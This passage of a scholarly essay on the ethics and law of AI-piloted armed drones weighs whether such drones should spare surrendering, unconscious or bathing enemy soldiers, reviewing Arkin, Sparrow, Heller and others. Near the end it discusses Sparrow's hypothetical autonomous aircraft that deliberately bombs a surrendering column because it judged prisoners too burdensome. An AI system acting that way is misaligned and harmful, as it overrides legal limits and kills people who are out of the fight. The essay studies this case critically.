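None of this protects the man bathing in the river. A helicopter pilot who shoots him does so because the law permits killing enemy soldiers, even while they wash. The pilot does not think the man threatens the helicopter and would not plead self-defence. The same is true of a pilot who shoots the man with the rifle, who by definition cannot harm the aircraft. The lack of a self-defence excuse is a reason to demand more certainty about who has surrendered or is unconscious. It does not expand the group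 of people a pilot must spare, unless Kahn is right that the permission to kill depends on the killer being in danger.

### Arkin's argument for restraint

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin uses robots' lack of a survival instinct as an argument for building armed ones. He writes that a robot does not need to protect itself by shooting before it is sure what it is looking at, because a commander can sacrifice it if necessary.

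Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers and to be free of fear and anger. He thinks they can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He says this probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A crew that expects an attack could misread a surrender in the same way.

Much of Arkin's article describes how badly people behave in war. He cites a US Surgeon General's report from 2006, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq said they had mistreated non-combatants, for example by hitting or kicking them unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic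 to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war in combat, and that a robot could do better without being perfect.

The survey was about civilians, so it is weak evidence of how often soldiers shoot people who are surrendering. It also cannot show that a robot would behave better. Beldon, who shares Arkin's hopes, observes that nearly two-thirds of the article is about human failings and that the virtues of machines have not yet been proven. In an introduction he added in 2022, Beldon admitted that the necessary artificial intelligence had developed more slowly than he expected. But he also cited Russian war crimes in Ukraine as further proof of how poorly people obey the law.

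Even if Arkin is right about what robots could do, an army might not use them that way. A drone has no life to lose by being cautious, but someone still has to set the confidence level its software must reach before it fires. A commander in a hurry could choose a lower threshold than a frightened conscript would.

Arkin's stated aim is to enforce the existing law and reduce harm to civilians and their property, ideally without making armies less effective. He was not arguing for mercy beyond what the law requires, so a robot that achieved all of this would spare a surrendering soldier but still kill one who was bathing.

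### Which excuses remain

With no human in the aircraft, self-defence is no longer a reason to fire early, but other reasons remain, and the most important is danger to other people. If a drone is covering a patrol as it crosses a field, a second's delay could get a soldier killed. Protecting that soldier can justify a quick shot just as self-defence can, and this reason applies equally to AI and human pilots.

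A commander may also want to save the drone. In his footnotes, Wood accepts that losing expensive machinery may be morally bad, since the money to replace it could have helped people elsewhere, but he thinks the value of preserving the robot will arguably not exceed the value of a human life. This needs a little more argument, because the price of a large military drone would save many lives if a government spent it on medicine, although governments rarely do this. A better reason for counting the drone is that it protects soldiers. If it is the only one protecting a company, losing it may lead to deaths, so the excuse is really about danger to other people.

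The price of the drone is often irrelevant. An army that sends a drone to explode on its target has already accepted losing it. The man with the rifle also cannot hit the drone above him, so nobody needs to kill him to protect it.

Lack of time is a harder excuse to reject. A small drone may have only a few minutes of battery left, after which it must attack, leave or crash. If it waits to see whether a man is surrendering, an active fighter may escape and kill someone later. But the law already accepts that risk by requiring armies to release prisoners they cannot evacuate. A low battery can justify breaking off the attack or choosing another target, but it is a poor reason to treat a doubtful surrender as false.

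### The remote pilot is already safe

Most of the argument from safety also applies to remote human pilots. The soldiers under a Reaper cannot kill a pilot in Nevada, so he has no more right than software to fire early out of fear for his life. He can wait, fly closer or ask a colleague what she sees. If the lack of a self-defence excuse justifies a stricter rule for AI pilots, armies should already have one for remote human pilots.

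The remote pilot still has some human excuses, since he may be tired or angry, or may have just watched people on his own side die. These can make a mistake more forgivable, but no army would write them into its rules as permission to shoot. Arkin adds that distance can make killing too easy, because someone who kills from far away can pretend he is not killing people.

Remote pilots in Ukraine are much less safe than those in Nevada, because the enemy hunts them and a longer radio transmission may give it more time to find them. They therefore have a reason to hurry that an AI pilot flying without a radio link would not have. But a soldier with his hands up is not the one hunting the pilot, so the danger gives the pilot a reason to end the flight but no reason to kill the soldier.

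The danger to aircrew varies even more. A helicopter crew hovering near a man with a rifle may be within his range and have to decide quickly. A bomber crew high above an enemy with no missiles that can reach them is about as safe as a drone pilot in Nevada. So the certainty required before firing should depend on how much danger waiting would create, whether or not the pilot is human. The same rule could apply to every attacker, though in practice it would be stricter for most drones than for an infantryman.

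### No more force than necessary

Another argument for a stricter rule concerns how much force a machine needs. In *Jus in Bello Necessity, the Requirement of Minimal Force, and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue that the principle of necessity in just war theory includes a requirement of minimal force. They say that work on autonomous weapons has overlooked this requirement, and with it the obligations combatants have towards each other. Arkin's article, for example, is mainly about protecting civilians. The requirement also limits what an army may do to soldiers it may lawfully attack.

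Wood bases a related argument on the claimed advantages of autonomous weapons. He assumes for the sake of argument that robots will identify threats quickly and accurately, aim better than any human and take risks that no soldier should have to take. He argues that forces using such capable weapons would have little need to kill anyone, and that unnecessary killing is wrong. He therefore accepts autonomous weapons but rejects lethal ones. Additional Protocol I bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and Wood thinks lethal autonomous weapons would probably break this rule. Even if they would not, he argues, states must show this through research and testing before deploying them.

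Wood's conclusion follows only if the robots are as good as he assumes. A small drone carrying a grenade cannot be relied on to wound a man without killing him, and even a carefully aimed bullet in the leg can cut an artery. The legal part of his argument also faces Schmitt's objection to Goodman's duty to capture, that a rule about which weapons an army may use is not a rule about when it may kill. But as the technology improves, Wood's moral argument gets stronger, while objections about missed surrenders get weaker.

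Minimal force serves an army better than Restrepo's mercy, because a pilot who helps to capture the bather, instead of letting him go, takes him out of the war. The army gets most of what it wanted from killing him, and he keeps his life. Even Zając, who rejects mercy for the bather, finds it uncontroversial that soldiers should capture enemies who are wholly in their power if they can do so without undue risk.

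A risk that would be undue for an infantryman may be acceptable for a drone, so a duty of this kind would require more of drones than of infantrymen. Such a duty would still help the bather only if infantry were nearby or he was willing to walk to the lines of the drone's side.

### The case for a looser rule

Under the more reasonable version of a looser rule, an AI pilot would kill whenever the law allowed, even where some human pilots would hold back. It still could not shoot combatants who were surrendering.

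One reason is that sparing an enemy may lead to more deaths later. Zając gives the example of Taliban fighters who were killing and terrorising local people while drones bombed them from out of reach. Software would also multiply the effect of any mercy. If one pilot's decision to spare a bathing soldier were written into the software of ten thousand drones, they would spare every bathing soldier they found, and some of those men would go on to kill.

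Sparrow has a good reply to the worry about later deaths in the case of surrender. Accepting a surrender saves the man who gives up and also soldiers on the winning side who would have died if the fighting had continued. If enemy soldiers learn that drones ignore attempts to surrender, they have less reason to stop shooting. The reply does not work for the bather, because he has not offered to stop fighting and sparing him does not end a battle. That worry is therefore a serious objection to protecting him, except when the pilot has good reason to think he will never fight again.

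Mercy does not always involve personal sacrifice. Lussu did make one, since he gave up his own shot at the Austrian officer and might have met him again. It could be argued that only someone in his position has the privilege of showing mercy, and that a drone does not, because it gives up nothing and puts only other people at risk. But a president who pardons a prisoner usually risks nothing from him, and can still be merciful because he has the authority to cancel the punishment. A drone has no such authority, but a commander may have it, and he can tell the drone whom to spare. He would then have to answer to the soldiers who bear the extra risk.

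Leaving mercy to humans could also mean that machines kill people whom soldiers would have spared, a problem defenders of a looser rule may overlook. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force*, law professors Shany and Shereshevsky point out that IHL generally permits soldiers to use force without requiring them to. They describe the law as a ceiling on violence. Soldiers usually stay below it, out of compassion, for political reasons or for no apparent reason. An army that programmed its weapons to attack every lawful target would turn that permission into an order. In the full article, *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they make this objection even to machines that follow the law better than people do.

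Nobody knows how often human soldiers hold back from killing when the rules allow it. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, and another which found that half of the F-86 pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns. Historians have seriously questioned the first figure, and a pilot may fail to fire because he never gets a good shot. But even if human pilots spare only one in twenty of the soldiers they find bathing, an army that replaces them with software that spares none will kill fifty more men for every thousand it finds.

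An army does not have to program its drones to attack every lawful target, though. Commanders often give human soldiers orders that are narrower than the law, and they could do the same with software. The ICRC (2026) also reads IHL as requiring human assessments that are specific to the context, so a commander should already be making choices about each use of the weapon. But a commander who decides in advance cannot look at a particular man and change his mind, as Lussu did.

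Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would weaken if engineers could build machines that sometimes held back. They doubt that anyone could copy human restraint without also copying the fear and hatred that make people use too much force. They also admit that machines might reduce suffering enough to outweigh their objection. They do not generally extend the objection to software that only recommends targets, because a remote pilot can still decide not to fire.

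The last argument for a looser rule is that the enemy can exploit drones that spare defenceless combatants. A human pilot's mercy is too unpredictable to plan around, but thousands of drones running the same program would all respond alike, and the enemy would soon learn what makes them hold fire. If they spare undressed men, for example, soldiers could strip to their underwear before carrying shells.

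This objection is much stronger against sparing a bathing soldier than against accepting surrender. Faking a surrender in order to attack is perfidy, and if the trick works on a drone, the drone may be the only loss. The law does not protect bathers, so pretending to bathe is not perfidy. If an army unilaterally decided to spare unaware soldiers, the enemy could therefore lawfully use such pretences to move men and shells under the army's drones.

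A developer could make the rule harder to exploit by having the drones spare bathers at random. If they spared one in twenty, they would match the human pilots in the earlier example, and no sensible soldier would rely on those odds to carry shells. But it seems grotesque for a man to live or die because of a random number. A defender might reply that his life already depends on whether the pilot holds fire, as Lussu did, or shoots, as Graves's sergeant did.

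### Four rules for the four soldiers

The table compares four rules that an army could give to any of the three attackers. The last three each add to IHL, so all four protect the man with his hands up and the unconscious man, but they differ over the other two.

| | IHL as it binds humans | IHL plus mercy to the unaware | Minimal force | A fair chance for the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Man with his hands up** | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare |
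| **Unconscious man** | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare |
| **Bathing soldier** | May kill | Spare while he is unaware and off duty | Capture or disable him if possible without undue risk; otherwise may kill | Let him dress and pick up his rifle first |
| **Man with the rifle** | May kill unless he surrenders | May kill unless he surrenders | Give him a chance to surrender if waiting endangers nobody; otherwise may kill | Spare him unless he has some chance of hitting back |
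| **Main cost to the side that adopts it** | Some of the men it spares fight again | Enemy soldiers can rest safely within reach of its drones | It loses time and surprise, and needs better equipment | It gives up the advantage of its better weapons |

IHL adds the least burden of these rules, because armies are already supposed to follow it. An AI pilot also needs cameras and software good enough to recognise a surrender, and it will break off some attacks because it wrongly takes an active fighter to be surrendering. In return, enemy soldiers have a reason to surrender sooner.

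Sparing unaware soldiers puts an army at a greater disadvantage, because a soldier spared while bathing returns to his unit rested. How much greater depends on what the enemy does. If both armies followed the rule, soldiers on both sides could wash in peace, and each army would get something back for the risk it took. An army that adopted the rule alone would bear all of the disadvantage, which would be greatest for an army that has few infantry and relies on drones to wear the enemy down. A legal rule at least has the advantage of binding both sides.

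How risky it is to use minimal force depends heavily on who is attacking. For a helicopter crew, giving the man with the rifle time to surrender could mean staying within his range, and the rule would not require them to take much risk. A remote pilot or an AI pilot could wait more safely, but the drone would need a way to tell the man what to do. The army might lose a few drones, some targets might escape, and other soldiers might have to collect the prisoners. If sending them would be too dangerous, the rule would allow the drone to kill.

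A rule that the target must have a fair chance would burden states the most and achieve the least. Schmitt and Thurnher write that states have an interest in weapons that let them use lethal force while minimising the risk to their own forces, and this rule would give up much of that advantage. A helicopter crew would have to come down within range of the man's rifle and might be killed. A drone could come down too, but the contest would still be unfair because the man would be risking his life against a machine that he could only break.

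## Can a machine be bound by honour, or only built to conform?

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child he could easily cheat, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does what honesty requires, but not for the sake of honesty. Pilots can also leave a surrendering man alive for different reasons. One holds fire because the man has given up, another because he fears a court martial, and a third because his missile has jammed. All three conform to the rule against killing people who have surrendered, but the pilot with the jammed missile is not following it, and only the pilot who cares that the man has given up is acting honourably.

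An AI drone pilot that holds fire does not quite fit any of these cases. A developer deliberately built in its restraint, perhaps out of respect for people who surrender, but the software itself has no such respect and does not understand why raised hands matter.

Arkin proposed fitting armed robots with an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objects that ethics is "a realm of meanings" rather than a list of rules. A list might separate murder from other killings, but it would not capture why murder is a great evil. People understand that only as part of a wider network of moral and emotional responses. Sparrow concludes that a machine could not behave ethically without becoming a full moral agent.

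The law requires much less than honour. A pilot who holds fire on a defenceless enemy complies with it even if he does so out of fear, or because his missile jammed. Software that never attacked anyone who was *hors de combat* would also comply on that point, and a developer could make sure that it never faked a surrender, so anything it still lacked would be something the law does not require.

### What the spared man loses

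A surrendering combatant has little reason to care why a drone spared him. He would be foolish to prefer an honourable human pilot to a machine less likely to kill him by mistake.

A defenceless combatant might care about the pilot's reasons if he could not surrender in the usual way. Suppose one of his arms is broken and he raises the other. A human pilot who knows why people raise their hands to surrender will probably understand, even if nobody has ever mentioned broken arms to him. Software may get it wrong if its developers did not foresee the case and its training did not cover it. Better software could reduce this practical disadvantage.

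Even if the software were perfect, another loss would remain, because survivors could never meet a person who had chosen to spare them. Charlie Brown, the bomber pilot whom Franz Stigler escorted out to sea, eventually met Stigler. If software had spared Brown, he could have traced the engineer who wrote it, but that engineer would never have made a decision about him. The loss is real, but small compared with Brown's life.

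Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, Alex Leveringhaus and Robin Geiss, emphasise that only a human can choose not to kill. Mercy seems to need someone who could have fired and decided not to. A drone that follows a fixed rule against firing on bathing soldiers has no such choice, since it will spare every bather it recognises.

However, mercy requires more than the ability to do otherwise. A drone that spared one bather in twenty at random could have killed the man it spared, but nobody would call it merciful. Lussu was merciful because he saw a reason to spare the Austrian officer and acted on it, even though he also had a reason to shoot. So a commander who orders his drones to spare bathers may be showing mercy to bathers as a category, but not to the particular man in the river.

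The freedom to show mercy can also make a death worse. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh points out that a man about to be killed by a human may feel anguish as well as terror, because his killer could take pity on him and will not. A man facing a machine at least knows that nobody is refusing him pity.

### Sparrow's argument from respect

Sparrow is mainly concerned with the people the machine kills. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that the rules of war rest on respect for persons. According to Nagel, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Even a soldier who kills an enemy must therefore treat him as a person, which includes asking whether he may be attacked. When an autonomous weapon selects a man and fires, it seems that no one has asked this about him or decided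 whether he should live.

Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. The robot could equally be a tool with which an officer kills. The officer does not know exactly whom the robot will attack, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If the officer who fires the missile can respect his victims, the officer who launches the robot presumably can too. But Sparrow notes that people who praise a weapon for making complex decisions on its own can hardly also insist that it merely transmits its commander's intentions.

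Sparrow therefore turns to what people express by sending a robot to kill someone. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is wrong because it shows contempt for him. Convention partly determines what counts as mutilation, and also which ways of killing are disrespectful. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He thinks most people already feel that killing by robot treats the victims like vermin, and that this is enough to justify a ban.

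The survey is weak evidence for such a broad claim. People may dislike killer robots because they expect them to malfunction, which has nothing to do with respect. Conventions also change, and soldiers who had watched drones accept surrenders might come to think that killing with artillery shows more contempt than killing with drones. Sparrow acknowledges that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of these weapons would like.

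The argument also gives little reason to treat the four soldiers differently. If sending a robot to kill a man is disrespectful, it is as disrespectful to the man with the rifle as to the bather. Sparrow concludes that the machine should not be hunting either of them, and a more merciful program would not change that.

### What the society that sends it loses

In 1959 the German philosopher Günther Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force pilot who was by then a psychiatric patient. Eatherly had played a relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima and felt immense guilt about it. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, opens with the two men's correspondence. Anders feared that technology was turning people into parts of a machine, and that they could contribute to terrible acts without knowing it.

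Eatherly's guilt did nothing for the people of Hiroshima, but someone troubled by a killing he took part in can tell his country what it has done. Brandon Bryant did this when he described killing sleeping men from a Predator. An army of AI drone pilots would have no such person. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer describe this as outsourcing the moral costs of killing.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), replies that whoever programs an autonomous weapon or switches it on may still feel guilty about what it does. He accepts that they may feel less guilt than a drone operator who watches the target on a screen. An army that wanted to narrow this difference could make them watch the footage.

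Heller also doubts that soldiers feel the weight of killing as often as critics suppose, because most soldiers in a firefight are trying to survive. He quotes someone he presents as a drone pilot, who said that killing people was "like squashing an ant" and that he and his friends might go for pizza afterwards. But the words match those of Steven Green, an American infantryman who spoke to the journalist Andrew Tilghman in Iraq in 2006. A US court later convicted Green of raping an Iraqi girl and murdering her and her family. The quotation is therefore not evidence about remote pilots, but it does support Heller's broader point, since Green had been physically close to the people he killed.

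### Virtues or rules for pilots who take no risk?

Some philosophers think that human pilots who kill from safety are already losing the virtues of a soldier. In his 2013 chapter "War Without Virtue?", Sparrow considered courage, loyalty, honour and mercy. Courage means overcoming fear, but a pilot thousands of kilometres away has nothing to fear. Loyalty involves making sacrifices for comrades, and the pilot makes none. Killing without risk of retaliation seems dishonourable, although Sparrow finds this intuition hard to explain. Mercy requires compassion, which is difficult to feel for people seen only on a screen, and a pilot who shares the decision to kill with a committee may not be free to spare anyone.

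In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) examine two conclusions drawn from such arguments. One is that armies must revise their idea of the military virtues, for example by putting more weight on restraint and compassion and less on physical courage. The other is that pilots who face no danger should rely mainly on rules. A soldier under fire cannot stop to interpret a rulebook, so armies try to give him a good character to guide him instead. A pilot working far from the fighting has time to consult the rules, and perhaps a lawyer.

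Rebera and Wood think both conclusions exaggerate the change. In 1139 a church council condemned the "murderous art" of crossbowmen and archers, but soldiers went on being brave and merciful after the arrival of crossbows, rifles and aircraft. They say the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that the virtues still matter. But many of those pilots work close to the front and are in great danger, so their conduct is better evidence of how drones affect the virtues than of how safety does.

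Rebera and Wood's case for judgement is stronger. Somebody has to notice that a situation falls under a rule, and to recognise when the rule needs an exception. They call this ability practical wisdom, and say that soldiers learn it through practice and by imitating good examples. If they are right, giving pilots more rules does not reduce their need for practical wisdom.

In *The Virtuous Drone Pilot* (2014), a master's thesis he wrote as a US Air Force captain, Chapa answers Sparrow more directly. He questions whether honour and loyalty require personal danger. He argues that a grocer or an electrician can be virtuous, so a drone pilot can be too, even if his work calls for virtue in different ways. Chapa also argues that drone pilots do take risks, because killing may harm them psychologically and an equally matched enemy could attack their bases at home. Since they take these risks for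 the benefit of other soldiers, he suggests that their work may even count as a sacrifice.

The evidence about psychological harm is mixed. Heller cites studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat. He also cites a 2013 study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber that compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for factors such as age and number of deployments, they found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses and counselling. The risk Chapa describes is therefore real, but it does not seem to distinguish drone pilots from other airmen.

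Chapa may be right about remote pilots, but nothing in his account applies to software. A program cannot be harmed by killing, so it sacrifices nothing, and it has no character to train. Inside an AI-piloted drone, rules fully replace virtues. People must still decide what the rules mean, but they now do this when they label the training pictures, set the confidence level for an attack and choose where to send the drone. They need the judgement and compassion that Rebera and Wood want in pilots, and they have to exercise them without seeing the combatant.

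### Heller's case that little is lost

Heller thinks that critics compare the machine with an idealised human, who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he intends. Decades of psychological research suggest that real soldiers instead look for evidence that fits what they already believe, cling to their first estimate and trust their own judgement too much. Fear, noise and lack of sleep make these tendencies worse.

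He also argues that the objections to autonomous weapons would rule out many older ones. An operator who releases a drone to hunt in an area does not know exactly what it will attack, but the same has been true since the 1960s of the Mark 46 torpedo, which seeks out any submarine in range. Infantrymen sometimes fire into a wood to find out whether anyone is there, without aiming at a particular person. People on the ground are no less faceless to a bomber crew at 25,000 feet than they would be to a machine.

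Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn defend a more traditional view of honour. They argue that it requires humans to risk sacrifice, so a weapon with no human in the loop cannot produce honour. Heller answers that many armies define honour as fighting within the law, which does not require anyone to be ready to die. He thinks that if machines could obey the law as well as soldiers do, insisting on sacrifice would only waste lives.

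Heller cites Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who hold that an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons. They nevertheless accept that if using such weapons would cut civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000, this might well outweigh the machine's lack of good reasons. It is hard to disagree, because it would be strange for a soldier to accept ten times the risk of being killed in order to be spared for the right reason.

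But Heller's standard is whether machines would obey international humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers do, so a drone could meet it and still kill every bathing soldier whom a human pilot would have spared. Heller does not count this against the machine, because he thinks sparing lawful targets is more likely to make war crueller than kinder.

### How soldiers behave

Laboratory research on bias has limited value for understanding combat because, as Heller notes, "Psychologists are not permitted to kill their test subjects." Surveys of soldiers at war provide more direct evidence. The figures Arkin used to show how badly soldiers behave came from an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. One in ten reported mistreating non-combatants, which is probably an underestimate because the survey relied on what they were willing to admit.

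*Effectiveness of Battlefield-Ethics Training during Combat Deployment*, a later study by Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011), tested whether soldiers can improve in an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 in Iraq. Halfway through a 15-month deployment, the soldiers watched film clips and discussed them with their leaders. The researchers surveyed random samples of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 three months after it. The share who said they had needlessly damaged private property fell from 13.6 to 5 per cent. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

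The study had no untrained comparison group, so something else, such as less fighting, may have caused part of the change. The training had also taught the soldiers which answers their commanders wanted to hear. Even so, a drop of this size after some film clips and discussion is a reason to doubt that soldiers are as hard to improve as Heller believes.

Neither survey measured how often soldiers shoot enemies who are trying to surrender, the figure most needed to compare human pilots with AI pilots.

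### Three critics and Heller's answer

The lawyer Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) makes this lack of figures one of its main objections to Heller. Nobody can say that machines make fewer targeting mistakes than humans without knowing how often humans make them. States also have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for machines.

Bo also thinks that comparing humans with machines is a mistake, because armies mostly combine them. People choose the training data and the patterns of behaviour that mark someone as a fighter, so their biases end up in the software, which then influences other people. She cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that nominates people as targets. One source said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. If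 such a strike kills the wrong person, the error is partly human and partly the machine's.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, deny that critics idealise soldiers. The two accept that humans are flawed, but argue that the laws of war were made for flawed humans, who at least understand what it means to kill. An infantryman who fires blindly into a wood understands what it would mean to kill someone there, even though he does not know whom he might hit. In their view, Heller idealises machines, because he compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine.

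Some of Heller's evidence deserves this criticism. He cites a Chinese company whose software sorts pictures of consumer goods, including clothes, with 94.78 per cent accuracy to show that machines recognise objects about as well as people do. His evidence that they can tell real guns from fake ones is a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. Neither task involved finding a muddy man in a trench from a moving aircraft. Even if the 94.78 per cent figure applied to recognising surrender, a drone would misjudge about five of every hundred men who surrendered.

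In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller agrees that companies exaggerate, but says his argument does not depend on any particular level of accuracy. He argues that an army should use an autonomous weapon only in situations where it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do, and that the army must prove this. He expects machines to meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He promises to join the campaign against them if they prove worse than soldiers in every setting.

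He adds that every complaint about training machines also applies to training people. No exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death, and a machine can practise without sleep or home leave. He also asks his critics to explain why a weapon with no understanding of death should make war more violent. A report on Project Maven, an American targeting system, gives Schwarz and Renic part of an answer. It described users approving up to 80 targets an hour. A weapon that kills faster and more cheaply may kill more people, even if it makes fewer mistakes per attack.

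Heller has the stronger argument about surrender. The man with his hands up needs his enemy to hold fire, and whether soldiers or machines are more likely to do so is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it yet. Bo's point about mixed teams changes what armies should measure, but they still need to measure it. Schwarz and Renic are more persuasive about the bather, because his life may depend on somebody understanding what it would mean to kill him, and a test of legal compliance gives that understanding no weight.

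### The column that tried to surrender

In the 2007 article "Killer Robots", Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The bombing results from the machine's reasoning, not a malfunction. It might, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

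*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) sets out why Sparrow thinks nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills. The designers built the machine to learn from experience and act in ways they could not predict, so they did not control what it did. Like an officer whose subordinate disobeys him, the commander who sent it is responsible only for what he ordered. The machine cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer. If engineers built one that could, its life would matter too, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to war instead of a soldier. Since Sparrow believes that someone must be responsible for every killing in war, he concludes that armies may not use such machines.

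Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller think this comparison defeats his own argument. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. Adults who give weapons to someone who is not competent to use them are at least negligent. Officers and politicians who sent out a machine that could not be trusted with prisoners would be at least negligent too.

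Simpson and Müller accept that a different gap can arise, and use a bridge as an example. Engineers design a bridge to survive certain loads and floods, and an official checks their work. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level".

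For some products, a single failure does not show whether they meet that level. Suppose regulators accept that a malaria drug will make one patient in a thousand hallucinate. To tell whether the drug stays within that limit, they have to look at everyone who took it. If it does, its maker is not to blame for the harm, but is still responsible for it because it knowingly sold a product that would hurt some people.

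Simpson and Müller ask whether killer robots redistribute the risks of war fairly, rather than whether somebody is to blame for every death. They argue that some robots could redistribute those risks fairly even though they would sometimes kill the wrong people, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make the robots.

Suppose that human pilots mistakenly kill one in fifty of the men who try to surrender to them. If drones did the same, surrendering men would be no worse off, and the army's own pilots would be safer. If drones killed one in ten, the army would be protecting its pilots by putting enemies who had already stopped fighting at greater risk, which is hard to call fair. Sparrow would object that even one in fifty is too many. In *Robots and respect* he writes that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself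 by pointing out that others kill three. But an army that takes every reasonable precaution and still makes mistakes is not negligent, and no army could fight if no mistakes were acceptable.

A more serious weakness in the bridge comparison is that the fairness of Simpson and Müller's test depends on who applies it. A bridge inspector works for the public who will cross the bridge, but the official who approves a drone works for the state that will send it, not for the enemy combatants who may die trying to surrender to it. Those combatants have no say in how many mistakes are acceptable, and the state has an obvious interest in setting the number high.

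Their account does, however, deal with Sparrow's original case, in which the soldiers had clearly surrendered. An AI drone pilot must be able to handle that kind of situation. A drone that bombs them is like a bridge that collapses under ordinary traffic rather than in a freak flood, and somebody who designed, approved or launched the drone is to blame.

Finding that person may still be difficult. Heller thinks this matters only if it is harder than with human soldiers, who also escape punishment when they honestly mistake a truck for a tank. Bo replies that we shouldn't be content with the existing gap. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how the analyst, the commander and everyone else involved in an air strike can each believe that a civilian's death was somebody else's fault. Software gives all of them one more thing to blame. Courts and investigators may also blame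 the wrong person. Bo notes that in some aviation accidents they still held the pilot responsible, even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. The officer who launched the drone could likewise be convicted over a setting he had no power to change.

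## Can a machine tell that someone is out of the fight?

Sparrow's imagined aircraft bombed a column of soldiers whose surrender it had detected. In practice, software is more likely to kill surrendering soldiers because it has not detected their surrender (a missed surrender). The opposite error is a false surrender reading, in which the software holds fire because it mistakes an active fighter for one who is surrendering. Any system will sometimes make both errors, and adjusting it to make fewer of one usually means making more of the other.

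Sparrow wrote *Twenty Seconds to Comply* in 2015 because he thought the debate about autonomous weapons had neglected this problem. Critics had mostly asked whether machines could tell soldiers from civilians. Sparrow assumed that they could in some settings, and asked whether they could also tell when a soldier had stopped being a lawful target. He saw no reason in principle why they couldn't, since people can, but he expected the task to stay difficult for perhaps several decades.

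### Seeing a soldier and seeing what he is doing

A surrendering soldier still wears his uniform, so to recognise his surrender, software has to detect that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up. Sparrow considered this much harder than identifying him as a soldier.

Computer vision has improved since 2015, when perception was part of the difficulty. Sparrow wrote then that even the most sophisticated systems could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving vehicle, in natural light and across a range of surroundings. Smoke and fog would make it worse. This is now out of date as a general account of computer vision. Ordinary phones can find a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in live video, and fitness apps use this to count press-ups. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, a cheap computer on a small drone picked out propane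 tanks at a petrol station.

Software that can find wrists and shoulders can usually tell when a man's hands are above his head. But he may be throwing a grenade, climbing out of a trench or shielding his face from the drone rather than surrendering. The pose is also harder to detect from a drone than from a phone, whose user stands in front of the lens in good light. A camera directly above a surrendering man shows little more than a head between two fists, and if he is half buried or behind a wall, it may show only one hand.

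Research on machines that assess wounds has mostly had a medical purpose. Since 2023 DARPA, the US defence research agency, has run a competition in which teams use drones and ground robots to find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance, so that medics know whom to treat first. The same technology might help a drone recognise and spare an unconscious soldier. But a serious wound does not by itself put a soldier out of the fight, and a soldier who hears a drone may play dead, which casualties in a medical exercise have no reason to do.

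An infantryman can shout at a man on the ground and see whether he moves. A drone's noise can unintentionally provide a similar test, because it may wake a sleeping man and make him run. If he stays where he is, he could be unconscious or pretending to be, and better cameras may not show which.

### The three intentions in a surrender

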